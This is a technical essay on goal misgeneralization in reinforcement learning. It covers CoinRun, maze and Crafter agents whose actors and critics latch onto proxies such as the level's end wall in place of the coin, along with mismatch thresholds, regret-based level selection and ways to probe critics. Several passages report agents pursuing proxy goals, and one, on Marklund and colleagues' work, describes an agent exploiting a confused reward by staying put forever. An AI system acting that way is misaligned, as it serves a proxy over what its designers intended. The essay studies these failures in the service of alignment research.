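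*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post based on a summer-school discussion, takes the more optimistic view that agents will usually learn the simplest goal that works in training. It argues that if a network has three parameters and a goal fixes only one of them, the networks that pursue this goal form a surface. If another goal fixes two, the networks that pursue it form a line. Gradient descent should be more likely to end up on the surface.

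The post applies this to CoinRun by comparing "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which is plainly more complex. But "pick up the coin" alone would also work in training, and it isn't obviously more complex than "go to the end". The post reports no experiments testing the idea. A reply suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many parameters they need. This fits Brown and Young's finding that early preferences can inhibit later ones.

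Brown and Young's model shows that researchers can make predictions when they know the relevant features in advance. Brown and Young had a list of ten colours and shapes, and hundreds of agents from which to estimate the effects of those features. Shah's objection is more serious when no such list exists. Even in CoinRun, researchers who considered only "the coin" and "the end of the level" would have missed the difference between an actor that moves right and a critic that responds to the wall.

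The objection is weaker when the question is whether a critic uses the coin or the wall, because there are only two main candidates and a researcher can vary each of them. A correct prediction would also help in designing the critic's training. If the critic is likely to rely on the wall, its training needs to include levels where the reward is not at the wall.

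## How much must the two features come apart in training?

A simple linear critic needs only a few dozen examples in which the coin is not at the end of the level. Real agents have needed many more. In the experiments that varied the share of such levels, agents mostly pursued the true goal once that share reached somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent. One maze agent kept using location as a proxy even though the reward was usually a little way from the spot it headed for. All of these experiments measured what agents did, so it isn't known how much the two features must differ in training for a real agent's critic to learn the true one.

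### The four combinations of coin and end

Suppose a critic's only inputs are whether a coin is directly in front of the agent and whether the end of the level is directly in front of it. The agent touches whatever is in front of it, and the episode ends. The return is 10 if the agent touches a coin and 0 if it doesn't.

| | At the end of the level | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Return 10: coin and end together are worth 10 | Return 10: the coin pays without the end |
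| No coin | Return 0: the end alone pays nothing | Return 0: an ordinary spot pays nothing |

Ordinary levels supply only states with both features or neither. The mismatch share, $p$, is the fraction of training states that have exactly one.

If the critic's value is a weighted sum, $V = w_c c + w_e e$, where $c$ (coin) and $e$ (end) are each 0 or 1, it needs only one kind of mismatch to learn the correct weights. Ordinary levels have the coin at the end and a reward of 10, so $w_c + w_e = 10$. If the critic also sees that an end without a coin gives no reward, then $w_e = 0$ and so $w_c = 10$. Seeing that a coin elsewhere gives a reward of 10 leads to the same weights.

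A neural network can also respond to combinations. We can represent this with a third weight, $w_b$, that counts only when both features are present:

$$V = w_c c + w_e e + w_b\, c e$$

If training includes ends without coins but no coins elsewhere, it fixes $w_e$ at 0 and the sum $w_c + w_b$ at 10. The critic may have learned that a coin earns reward only at the end. Gradient descent starting from zero weights splits this sum equally between $w_c$ and $w_b$, so the critic assigns a coin elsewhere a value of 5.

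If training includes coins elsewhere but no empty ends, $w_c$ must be 10 and the other two weights must cancel. If all three weights start at zero, $w_e$ and $w_b$ rise at first, then return to 0 as training on the coins elsewhere raises $w_c$ to 10, which is the correct result. But if the critic has already learned to rely on the end and starts with $w_e = 10$, gradient descent takes it to $w_e = 5$ and $w_b = -5$, so it still gives an empty end a value of 5. To rule out every wrong combination, training must include both coins elsewhere and empty ends.

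Moving the coin makes both kinds possible in one level, but an episode usually gives the correct return for only one of them. Touching the coin ends the episode, so the agent can't go on to reach the empty end. If the agent runs past the coin instead, it reaches the empty end but never observes the reward for touching the coin.

### How slowly a linear critic learns the difference

We can describe the critic with two weights by their sum, $S = w_c + w_e$, and their difference, $D = w_c - w_e$. The critic learns $S$, which should be 10, from ordinary levels. It learns $D$ only from mismatched states, and $D$ is 10 if the critic relies on the coin and −10 if it relies on the end.

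Suppose both features are present in half of all states, and the two kinds of mismatch are equally common. With a learning rate $\eta$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(R - V)^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the expected errors in $S$ and $D$ by

$$1 - \eta\left(1 + \frac{p}{2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \eta\,\frac{p}{2}$$

respectively. With $p = 0.02$, the numbers multiplying $\eta$ are 1.01 and 0.01, so the critic learns the difference about 100 times more slowly than the sum. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error in $S$ halves in six or seven steps, but the error in $D$ takes about 700.

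If both weights start at zero, the critic soon gives each feature about 5 points. It then spends thousands of steps moving the end's share to the coin. After the first 700 of those steps, the end still has about 2.5 points. A stronger proxy makes this worse. If the end is three times as strong a feature as the coin, the critic begins the slow phase with nine-tenths of the value on the end, and the ratio between the speeds of the fast and slow phases rises to about 280.

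These delays fit within a long training run. The settings that Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun imply at least 24 gradient steps in each of roughly 3,000 rounds, or more than 70,000 in total. But a real network also has to learn to detect the coin, and the policy has to keep producing mismatched states while the network learns.

### How many examples are enough?

Returns are noisy, so the critic also needs enough examples to average out the noise. Suppose it trains on $n$ states, of which $np$ are mismatched, half of each kind. The average return in the coin-only states estimates $w_c$, and the average in the end-only states estimates $w_e$. If individual returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each average has a variance of $2\sigma^2/(np)$. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore

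$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{np}$$

Estimating $D$ with a standard error of 1 takes 36 independent mismatched states when $\sigma = 3$. A sample of about 1,800 states would contain that many if 2 per cent were mismatched. This precision is more than enough to distinguish the coin-based critic from the end-based one, because their values of $D$ differ by 20. The 36 states can all be of one kind, provided that ordinary levels have already fixed the sum.

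Consecutive frames from an episode share the same outcome, so they are not independent. 36 independent states therefore means something closer to 36 episodes, which is still very few. If an episode lasts 200 steps on average, 200 million steps contain a million episodes. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of them gives 20,000 examples and a standard error of about 0.04. Moving it in one episode out of 10,000 gives 100 examples and a standard error of 0.6.

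A critic with ready-made features and a fixed policy could therefore learn the difference from very rare mismatches. In the experiments, agents failed even with thousands of examples, so the number of examples can't be the main obstacle.

### A share of levels is different from a share of states

Researchers usually choose the share of levels in which the coin moves, but the critic trains on the states that the policy visits. The share of those states that come from levels where the coin moves can differ greatly from the share of levels, because an agent that misses the coin can keep jumping against the right-hand wall until the 1,000-step limit, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did.

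Take 1,000 episodes, 20 of them with a moved coin. Suppose the following:

- The 980 ordinary episodes last 200 steps each, with the end of the level in view for the last 30.
- The agent runs into 12 of the 20 moved coins by accident, after 100 steps each. This is close to the 59 per cent that Armstrong and colleagues measured.
- In the other 8 episodes, it reaches the empty end after 200 steps and stays there for the remaining 800.

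The agent then spends 6,400 of its 205,200 steps, or 3.1 per cent, at an empty end. About 18 per cent of the states that show the end of the level have no coin there, although the coin moved in only 2 per cent of levels. If the agent had missed all 20 moved coins, it would have spent 7.4 per cent of its steps at an empty end.

Coins away from the end are much rarer in the data. If each of the 12 collected coins was in view for 30 steps, they supply 360 states, about one for every 18 states at an empty end. The 8 missed coins supply another 240 states if they were in view for as long, but the return in those states is 0. A critic that estimates on-policy value correctly would value a coin in mid-level at about 6 points, since the agent collects 60 per cent of them. It would learn the full value only after the actor had learned to fetch them.

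In CoinRun, the agent has to pass through most of the level to reach the end, so it is fairly likely to come near a coin placed elsewhere along the way. In a maze, however, an agent heading for one corner may never go near a reward in another.

Standing at an empty end also corrects a bootstrapped critic less than one might expect. Suppose the critic outputs 10 there and the next picture looks the same. The one-step residual is

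$$0 + 0.999 \times 10 - 10 = -0.01$$

With the CoinRun setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, adding up the later residuals gives a target only about 0.2 below the current output, even though the true return is 0. A large correction comes when the time limit ends the episode (if the program treats this as an ordinary ending), but it reaches back only a few dozen steps. The small corrections add up over many rounds, but until they do, 800 frames at an empty end correct the critic far less than 800 examples with a target of 0 would.

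### Experiments that moved the coin or the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. With random coins in just 2 per cent of levels, agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end in tests, and larger shares made this failure rarer still. If these agents trained on 100,000 levels, as in the main experiment, 2 per cent is about 2,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share except zero, so fewer than 2,000 might have been enough.

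Shah, Varma and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes CoinRun agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level and later collected coins placed anywhere. Positions were spaced 10 per cent of the level apart, so the training coins could be 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along, and about two-thirds of the training levels would have had a coin before the end. The result shows that agents can generalise from small displacements to large ones, but not that they would still do so if small displacements were rare in training.

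These agents also differed from those of Langosco and colleagues in having a memory and training with V-MPO, another actor-critic method. The results for these agents are averages over ten random seeds.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and enlarged this region from one training run to the next. They then tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising.

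The share of levels where the two features differ can't explain this result alone. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a five-by-five region, it is away from the exact corner in 96 per cent of levels, but going to the corner still brings the agent within a few squares of the cheese every time. The upper right part of the maze therefore remains a guide to where the reward is, even though the exact corner is usually the wrong target. In CoinRun, by contrast, even a few randomly placed coins can be far from the end of the level.

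Small displacements worked in CoinRun but not in the maze, possibly because of what each agent sees. A CoinRun picture shows only part of the level, so a coin 20 per cent before the end may appear without the end wall in view. A Procgen maze agent can see the whole maze, so the cheese and the corner appear together in every picture. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different training methods.

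A further experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows that an agent can pursue a proxy without abandoning the true goal. The agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it from monsters but earned no points. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it still collected some apples.

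The rewards in this game distinguished apples from shields, since the agent got points for apples and never for shields. Training mostly lacked situations without monsters, where collecting shields would have been a mistake. An agent trained on 100-step episodes met such situations and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Why a rare mismatch may leave the proxy in place

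The most systematic study of the share of levels where the two features differ is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short of the best true return by more than some amount $C$. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ after training, and all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

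They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible training return, yet pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls short of the best true return by more than $\beta C$. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in the ordinary levels, where pursuing the proxy is also the best way to pursue the true goal, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

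If the proxy and the true feature differ in 1 per cent of levels, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 of the return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce this policy. The theorem doesn't show that it will, because the theorem makes no assumptions about inductive bias.

The theorem is about policies, and a critic's loss works differently because it squares the errors. In the example with four combinations, a critic that relies only on the end is wrong by 10 in every mismatched state, which adds $100p$ to its average squared error. At $p = 0.02$ this adds 2, compared with 9 from noise if $\sigma = 3$, so training has a substantial error to remove. At $p = 0.0001$ it adds only 0.01, and training might end before removing it.

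### Thresholds of about 1 and 10 per cent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained PPO agents in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels. The table gives the share at which ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels began to produce the intended behaviour.

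| Environment | Rewarded for | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reaching the cheese | top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reaching the cheese | a dish, usually under the cheese | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | opening chests | collecting keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they got a low true return but a high proxy score. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy score is harder to define, they carried more keys than they could use. So they failed because they pursued the wrong thing, not because they were generally unable to cope with new levels.

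These agents saw many distinguishing levels. Each round of training used 256 new levels for 128 steps, so a run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. When 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, an agent in Cheese in the Corner would have met around 16,000 of them. Walls made the cheese unreachable in about 7 per cent of these, leaving almost 15,000 useful examples, but the agent still headed for the corner.

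Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When the share of distinguishing levels was smaller, longer training helped less, and even 1,500 million steps didn't match what better level selection could achieve in 200 million. The linear critic would account for the gradual improvement but not the remaining failures, since it eventually learns the difference between the two features at any share above zero.

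The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. The agent's input in Cheese on a Dish was several grids, called channels, each marking the position of one kind of thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately gave the dish six identical channels and the cheese only one. When they reduced the dish to one channel, agents were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding channels made ordinary training much more likely to fail. This fits how a linear critic would behave if all seven channels were equally strong, since it would assign six-sevenths of the value to the dish before any mismatch appeared.

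A proxy with six channels had a lower threshold than a corner, which may seem odd. The way episodes end may explain this. Stepping onto an empty dish ends the episode, so a critic that predicted a reward of 1 there immediately gets a residual of −1. A mouse that reaches an empty corner can stay there until the 128-step limit, and each step gives a residual of only −0.001. But a corner is also a fixed place, while a dish is an object whose position changes between levels, so the difference in thresholds may have nothing to do with the critic.

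A single threshold also doesn't show partial success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze layout with the cheese in 122 different positions. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, agents reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in certain positions. An agent may therefore respond to the cheese in some parts of the maze and ignore it in others.

### Choosing levels by regret

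If a small share of useful levels is the problem, one can train on those levels more often. The difficulty is finding them without already knowing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected true return of policy $\pi$ in that level. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. A program that selects levels with high regret therefore selects levels that separate the two goals.

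The extreme version of this is minimax expected regret, which selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible true return after training, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that plays every level optimally has no regret, so the minimum is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$, and its regret after training can't exceed that.

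The guarantee covers only levels the selecting program could have chosen. It also assumes the agent can see the whole level. In CoinRun, the agent sees only part of it, and even the best policy may have some regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases, but with a weaker bound.

Of the two practical methods tested, prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods worked with 1 per cent distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. When ACCEL used exact regret values, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000.

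Neither method can repeat a kind of level that has not appeared in training. Without levels that distinguish the proxy from the true reward feature, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

Calculating exact regret also requires the best possible return, which is rarely known outside small grid worlds. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return. If the agent has never reached the displaced cheese, both numbers are zero, so the estimated regret is zero and the method doesn't select a level that it should. The agent's failure to reach the cheese is also why the critic lacks examples. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the estimates were badly off because agents were unlikely to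 achieve a high return by chance in levels with few chests.

Selecting levels with a low return instead of high regret doesn't solve the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner. For most training mixes, around 80 per cent of the stored levels had cheese that no agent could reach. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels.

Regret-based selection should help a critic too, because it changes the states the critic trains on. In the linear calculation, raising the mismatch share from 1 to 20 per cent would make the critic learn the difference 20 times faster. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported no measurements of their agents' critics, so their results can't confirm this.

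### Would a critic have the same threshold?

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that compared the outputs of critics trained with different rates of mismatch between the two features. Langosco and colleagues reported measurements of the CoinRun critic only for training with the coin always at the end of the level. They showed that actors behaved better when the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, but they did not show what those actors' critics responded to.

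The critic could learn to distinguish the coin from the end sooner than the actor does, because a critic that overvalues an empty end makes a large error every time the agent gets there, even if the actor has no better option by then. But an actor that learns to fetch displaced coins rarely reaches an empty end afterwards. The critic then stops receiving the states that would correct its estimate, and it could keep giving the empty end a high value while the agent behaves perfectly. In the three-weight example, a critic that initially relies on the end and is then trained only on coins elsewhere keeps half of the value it gave the end.

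One could train CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in, say, 0, 0.1, 1, 2 and 10 per cent of levels, then compare each critic's output for all four combinations of coin and level end, each present or absent. One would need to test every critic on the same images, since better agents would themselves produce fewer images of the end of a level without a coin.

### Moving the coin leaves other proxies intact

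Changing the training levels separates the coin only from the features that the change affects. Placing the coin randomly separates it from both the end wall and the distance travelled. Leaving the coin at the far right and adding similar walls mid-level would make the wall a worse predictor, but distance would predict as well as before. The critic might then change while the actor, which appeared to have learned to move right, behaved as before.

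Placing the coin at random still leaves some features that always accompany it. In the version of CoinRun used in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the program drops each coin until it lands on something solid, so a coin never hangs in the air. The coin also keeps its usual colour and shape, so varying only its position doesn't separate those two features. A critic could learn to value any small yellow object and still predict every return correctly.

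Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty with making training more diverse, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation. With regret-based selection, designers don't need to name the proxy, but the level generator must still be able to produce the relevant levels. If it can't produce a yellow object that gives no reward, no choice of coin positions will teach the critic to tell such an object from a coin.

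## What can a reading of the critic show about which feature it learned?

A well-designed reading can show which feature the critic's output depends on, but the meaning of that dependence varies with the training levels. If the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the reading shows how the network extrapolates to unfamiliar pictures. If the coin was often elsewhere, the reading shows what the critic learned from the difference.

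### Editing one feature at a time

The cleanest test uses four otherwise identical versions of a single game state: one with both the coin and the end of the level, one with only the coin, one with only the end, and one with neither. The table shows what five possible critics would output if the agent were about to touch whatever is in front of it and the episode then ended.

| What the critic uses | Both | Coin only | End only | Neither | Interaction |
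|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The end | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the value from each | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Both are necessary | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two versions of the state would not be enough. If we only remove the coin at the end of the level, a critic that uses the end looks the same as one for which either feature is enough, because neither output falls. If we only add a coin elsewhere, a critic that uses the end looks the same as one that needs both features. The last column is the interaction,

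$$I = V_{\text{both}} - V_{\text{coin}} - V_{\text{end}} + V_{\text{neither}}$$

which is zero when each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other.

Comparing versions of the same state is also more precise than comparing averages over different pictures. For the CoinRun comparison, a plausible standard error was about 1.1 per cent of the critic's range. If the effect of removing the coin varies by only 2 per cent of the range from picture to picture, 158 edited pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.16 per cent.

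Editing the game's state and letting the game redraw the picture is safer than painting over pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out that pixel edits can produce images the game would never generate. They also warn about "fat-hand" edits, which unintentionally change something else that matters. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the wall also changes its distance from the agent, and deleting the wall opens a new route. A useful control is to replace a harmless crate of the same size as the coin. If that changes the critic's output as much as removing the coin does, the coin probably isn't the reason the output changed.

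### A correct critic may not respond to a coin

The main confound is that the critic predicts the return of the current policy. A critic may have learned that coins give reward but also that the agent will jump over a particular coin, in which case it is correct not to raise its output for that coin.

Suppose the agent is 200 steps from the end of a level and certain to get there safely. We put a coin 20 steps ahead of it, either as a second coin or by moving the one at the end. With a discount of 0.999, the correct values are:

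| Edit | What the agent does at the nearer coin | Correct value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.2 | |
| Second coin added | always touches it | 9.8 | +1.6 |
| Second coin added | always jumps over it | 8.2 | 0 |
| Only coin moved | touches it 60 per cent of the time | 5.9 | −2.3 |
| Only coin moved | always jumps over it | 0 | −8.2 |

The agent can't see the end of the level, so it sees the same image whether a coin was added mid-level or moved there from the end. A well-informed critic could raise its output, lower it or leave it unchanged, so if a mid-level coin has no effect on the output, that is weak evidence about what the critic learned.

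Two kinds of state avoid the problem. In the first, the agent can't miss the coin, for instance because the coin fills a tunnel one tile high. Adding such a coin changes the correct value most where the agent would otherwise fail. Just in front of a hazard that the agent almost never survives, it raises the correct value from near 0 to near 10. The second is the end of a level with no coin anywhere, which is worth 0 whatever the agent does. The image has to show the ground at the foot of the wall, so that the coin is visibly missing, because ordinary training probably includes some frames in which the coin is there but out of view.

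We can also measure the confound directly. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent play on from each edited state and compare the network's estimate $\hat v(s)$ with the return $v_\pi(s)$ that the agent actually gets:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

The value estimate error is the difference between the critic's output and the average return. For a CoinRun edit, one would compare the change in the critic's output with the change in the average return. If the return doesn't change, the output shouldn't either, and the edit can't separate the hypotheses. If the return falls by 10 and the output doesn't change, the critic isn't using the feature correctly. A hundred replays of a state would estimate a return between 0 and 10 with a standard error of at most 0.5.

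The CoinRun result holds up fairly well against this objection. Langosco and colleagues found no discernible effect of the coin even at the end of the level, where a critic that relied on the coin should have given a much lower output when it was missing. Their averages don't separate pictures that show the foot of the wall from pictures that cut it off, so some of the high outputs without a coin may have been justified. This would be a problem only if the cut-off pictures made up a large part of the sample.

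The mid-level comparisons are harder to interpret, but the confound is weaker there than it looks. Ordinary levels have no mid-level coins, so a critic trained on them could predict that the agent will skip one only by generalising from other situations, perhaps through the layers it shares with the actor. The confound is more serious when training includes some randomly placed coins, because the critic can then learn which ones the agent misses.

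### A diamond and the pickaxe that can mine it

The Crafter experiments of Naderi and colleagues are the best worked example of this kind of test. The researchers edited the symbols that describe the game's state, not its pixels. Before looking at the critic's outputs, the experimenter says which version of a state should get the highest output. The expected-ordering score is the percentage of states in which that version does. The version with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe scored 95.6 per cent (3,330 of 3,483 states).

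The choice of states largely avoids the on-policy confound. Naderi and colleagues took each state from the moment just before the agent mined its first diamond of the episode, when it was facing the diamond and holding the pickaxe. The agent was about to collect the reward, so a critic that had learned the rule should have predicted it.

The score rules out a critic that responds only to the diamond, since removing the pickaxe would not change that critic's output. It doesn't rule out a critic that adds a fixed amount for the diamond and another for the pickaxe, because the total is still highest when both are present. To show that the critic responds to the diamond only when the pickaxe is present, one would also need to check that a diamond adds almost nothing without the pickaxe. A sum is less plausible here because a fuller inventory usually lowers the critic's output, so the pickaxe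 would have to be an exception.

The same test with iron ore and the stone pickaxe scored 87.7 per cent. In a simpler comparison, the critic gave a ripe plant a higher value than an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of states. The average difference was 0.65, compared with a reward of 1 for eating a plant for the first time.

The inventory effect is closer to the CoinRun problem, because the critic apparently used the agent's items as a proxy for the remaining reward. The 89.1 per cent result came from 10,000 episodes, with one observation taken a fifth of the way through each and another four-fifths through. Swapping the inventories in the two observations doesn't change which achievements the agent has already earned. But Naderi and colleagues didn't measure how much reward the agent earned from the swapped states onward, so it isn't clear how wrong the critic's estimates were.

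In Crafter, unlike in CoinRun, ordinary play includes mismatches between the proxy and the true reward feature, so the diamond result doesn't show that a critic can find the true feature when the two always coincide. Naderi and colleagues didn't count how often the agent came across a diamond without a pickaxe, but the opposite mismatch was common. Around the point in training when they tested the critic, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 96.6 per cent of episodes but collected a diamond in only 30.5 per cent.

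### Outputs for unfamiliar pictures

An edited picture may change the critic's output just because it is unlike anything in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of image and text networks often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activations in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms determine most of the output.

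For a critic trained with squared-error loss, this constant would be the average training target. In a level that takes 300 steps to finish safely, the average value is about 8.6 and the value just before the coin is about 10. An edit that makes the picture look strange could therefore lower the critic's output by up to 1.4 points. A critic that relies on the coin might show a similar drop, so one would use the control edit to tell the two cases apart.

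In CoinRun, removing the coin had no detectable effect on the critic's output. The output did fall after the agent ran through the end wall, but this could be partly a drift towards the training average. The results of Witty and colleagues also fit this pattern. They tested a network trained on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, after small changes such as filling in a few line segments of the board or moving the player's starting point. The agent often stood still and earned very little, but the network consistently overestimated the value of these states, as it would if its output stayed near the training average.

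Kang and colleagues tested networks trained on fixed datasets, and none of these were critics. They also found exceptions to their main finding, including images altered to fool the network. The finding is a reason to include a control, but we can't use it to predict what a particular critic will do.

### Attribution maps and probes

Attribution maps are better for choosing which edits to test than for replacing those tests. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents that researchers had based on such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested some similar claims by changing the game. In Amidar, the maps marked the displayed score as important. The agent played worse when the score was replaced with random numbers and was harmed much less when it was frozen, but the maps looked similar in both cases. So a map can show that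 a feature affects the network's output without showing how. Their maps mostly concerned the choice of actions, but the same problem applies to the CoinRun critic's map, in which the end wall stood out more than the coin.

A probe tests whether the network represents the coin, not whether the output depends on it. It is a small model that someone trains on a network's activations to predict, say, whether a coin is in the picture. Suppose the critic's output is $V = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations in its last hidden layer. If removing the coin changes the activations by $\Delta h$, the output changes by

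$$\Delta V = w \cdot \Delta h$$

Suppose a critic has two activations $h$ with output weights $w = (2, 0)$, and a coin changes $h$ by $(0, 3)$. A probe can detect every coin perfectly from the second activation, but the coin has no effect on the output because that activation's weight is zero.

The probe is more useful if one then edits the activations to remove the direction that encodes the coin and measures how the critic's output changes. This tests whether the output depends on that direction. *Understanding RL Vision* did a similar test for hazards by editing weights. It also helps to run the probe on an untrained network for comparison, since random convolutional layers already preserve much of the image.

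### How many critics?

Training many networks matters most when the proxy and the true feature always coincide, because the loss then doesn't determine which one a critic will use. Testing more pictures can't replace training more networks. The 950 images in the CoinRun comparison show how outputs vary between pictures, and the 10,000 Crafter episodes show how they vary between states, but neither shows how critics vary between training runs.

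Naderi and colleagues trained their main agent with a single random seed. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds, but they don't say how many they used for the critic measurements. If five independently trained critics all rely on the end of the level, up to 45 per cent of critics trained the same way could still rely on the coin, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten such critics would lower this limit to 26 per cent, and 30 would lower it to just under 10 per cent. Each CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so most research groups could do ten.

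### A high value is not a reward

A high output at the end wall doesn't show that the critic treats the wall as rewarding, because the critic estimates value, which includes reward still to come. In CoinRun, the start of a 300-step level gives no reward but has a correct value of 7.4, because the agent has yet to reach the coin. The critic's mistake is to predict a reward at the end of the level when there is no coin there.

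Byrnes once described it as an alignment problem that a learned value function will differ from the reward function. A commenter replied that nobody should want them to be equal. If the reward is for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because whoever is there will soon be at the bottom. The commenter argued that the right standard is whether the value function solves the Bellman equation for the given reward and environment. Byrnes explained that he had been thinking of a system that imagines a whole plan and then judges it, so the judgement should match the plan's total reward. He agreed that he had been switching between two meanings, and that the worry should be about values that differ from the expected sum of rewards.

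Treating values as rewards can have serious consequences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions $\hat r$ that mix the true reward $r$ with the optimal value $V_*$:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward, and $\beta$ measures the degree of confusion. Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that gives a reward of $-1$, and reaches a goal that gives a large reward $M$, then returns to the common state.

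Suppose $M = 100$ and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. This cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 in the intermediate state because that state leads to the goal. Under this mistaken reward, the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises it therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion can cause this failure in this environment, if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

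Reward functions learned from human choices can reflect what people expect to gain later as well as what they want now. A critic's output also includes expected later reward, so it would be a bad reward function even if the critic were perfect. One step from the coin, the correct value is 9.99. An agent that received this amount as reward on every step would do best to stand beside the coin until time ran out, without touching it.

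### Does a reading add anything to a behavioural test?

One possible objection is that reading the critic is unnecessary. If the coin was always at the end of the level in training, a reading only shows how the network extrapolates. If the coin was often elsewhere, the agent has probably learned to fetch it, and we can see that by watching the agent play.

A reading can't show that a critic trained only on ordinary levels has identified the cause of its reward, but it is still worth knowing how the network extrapolates. Several functions fit the training levels equally well, and the extrapolation shows which one the critic learned and what it would output if coins began to appear elsewhere. If training then continued, it would start from those outputs.

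Contrary to the other half of the objection, an agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal what its critic learned. In the CoinRun agent that ran through the wall, the actor and critic had learned different proxies. An agent can also behave well while its critic still overvalues an empty end of the level that the agent no longer visits. A behavioural test may settle what the agent pursues, but finding out what the critic learned requires examining the critic.

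A reading can also help to separate a failure to value something from a failure to get it. The Crafter agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of the test episodes. From this figure alone, one couldn't tell whether its critic had learned what diamonds are worth. The edited states suggest that it had, at least when a diamond was within reach. (They all came from episodes in which the agent succeeded, so they don't show how the critic valued diamonds in the others.)

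The critic's outputs also suggested why the Crafter agent ended 69 per cent of episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. The critic's output just before was negative in about 72 per cent of cases. Crafter subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each point of health lost and adds 0.1 for each point regained. With a discount of 0.99, losing a point and regaining it 20 steps later has a net value of about −0.018. An agent with few achievements left to earn could therefore do better by ending the episode. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected more diamonds. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because the penalty would have discouraged the behaviour whatever its cause.

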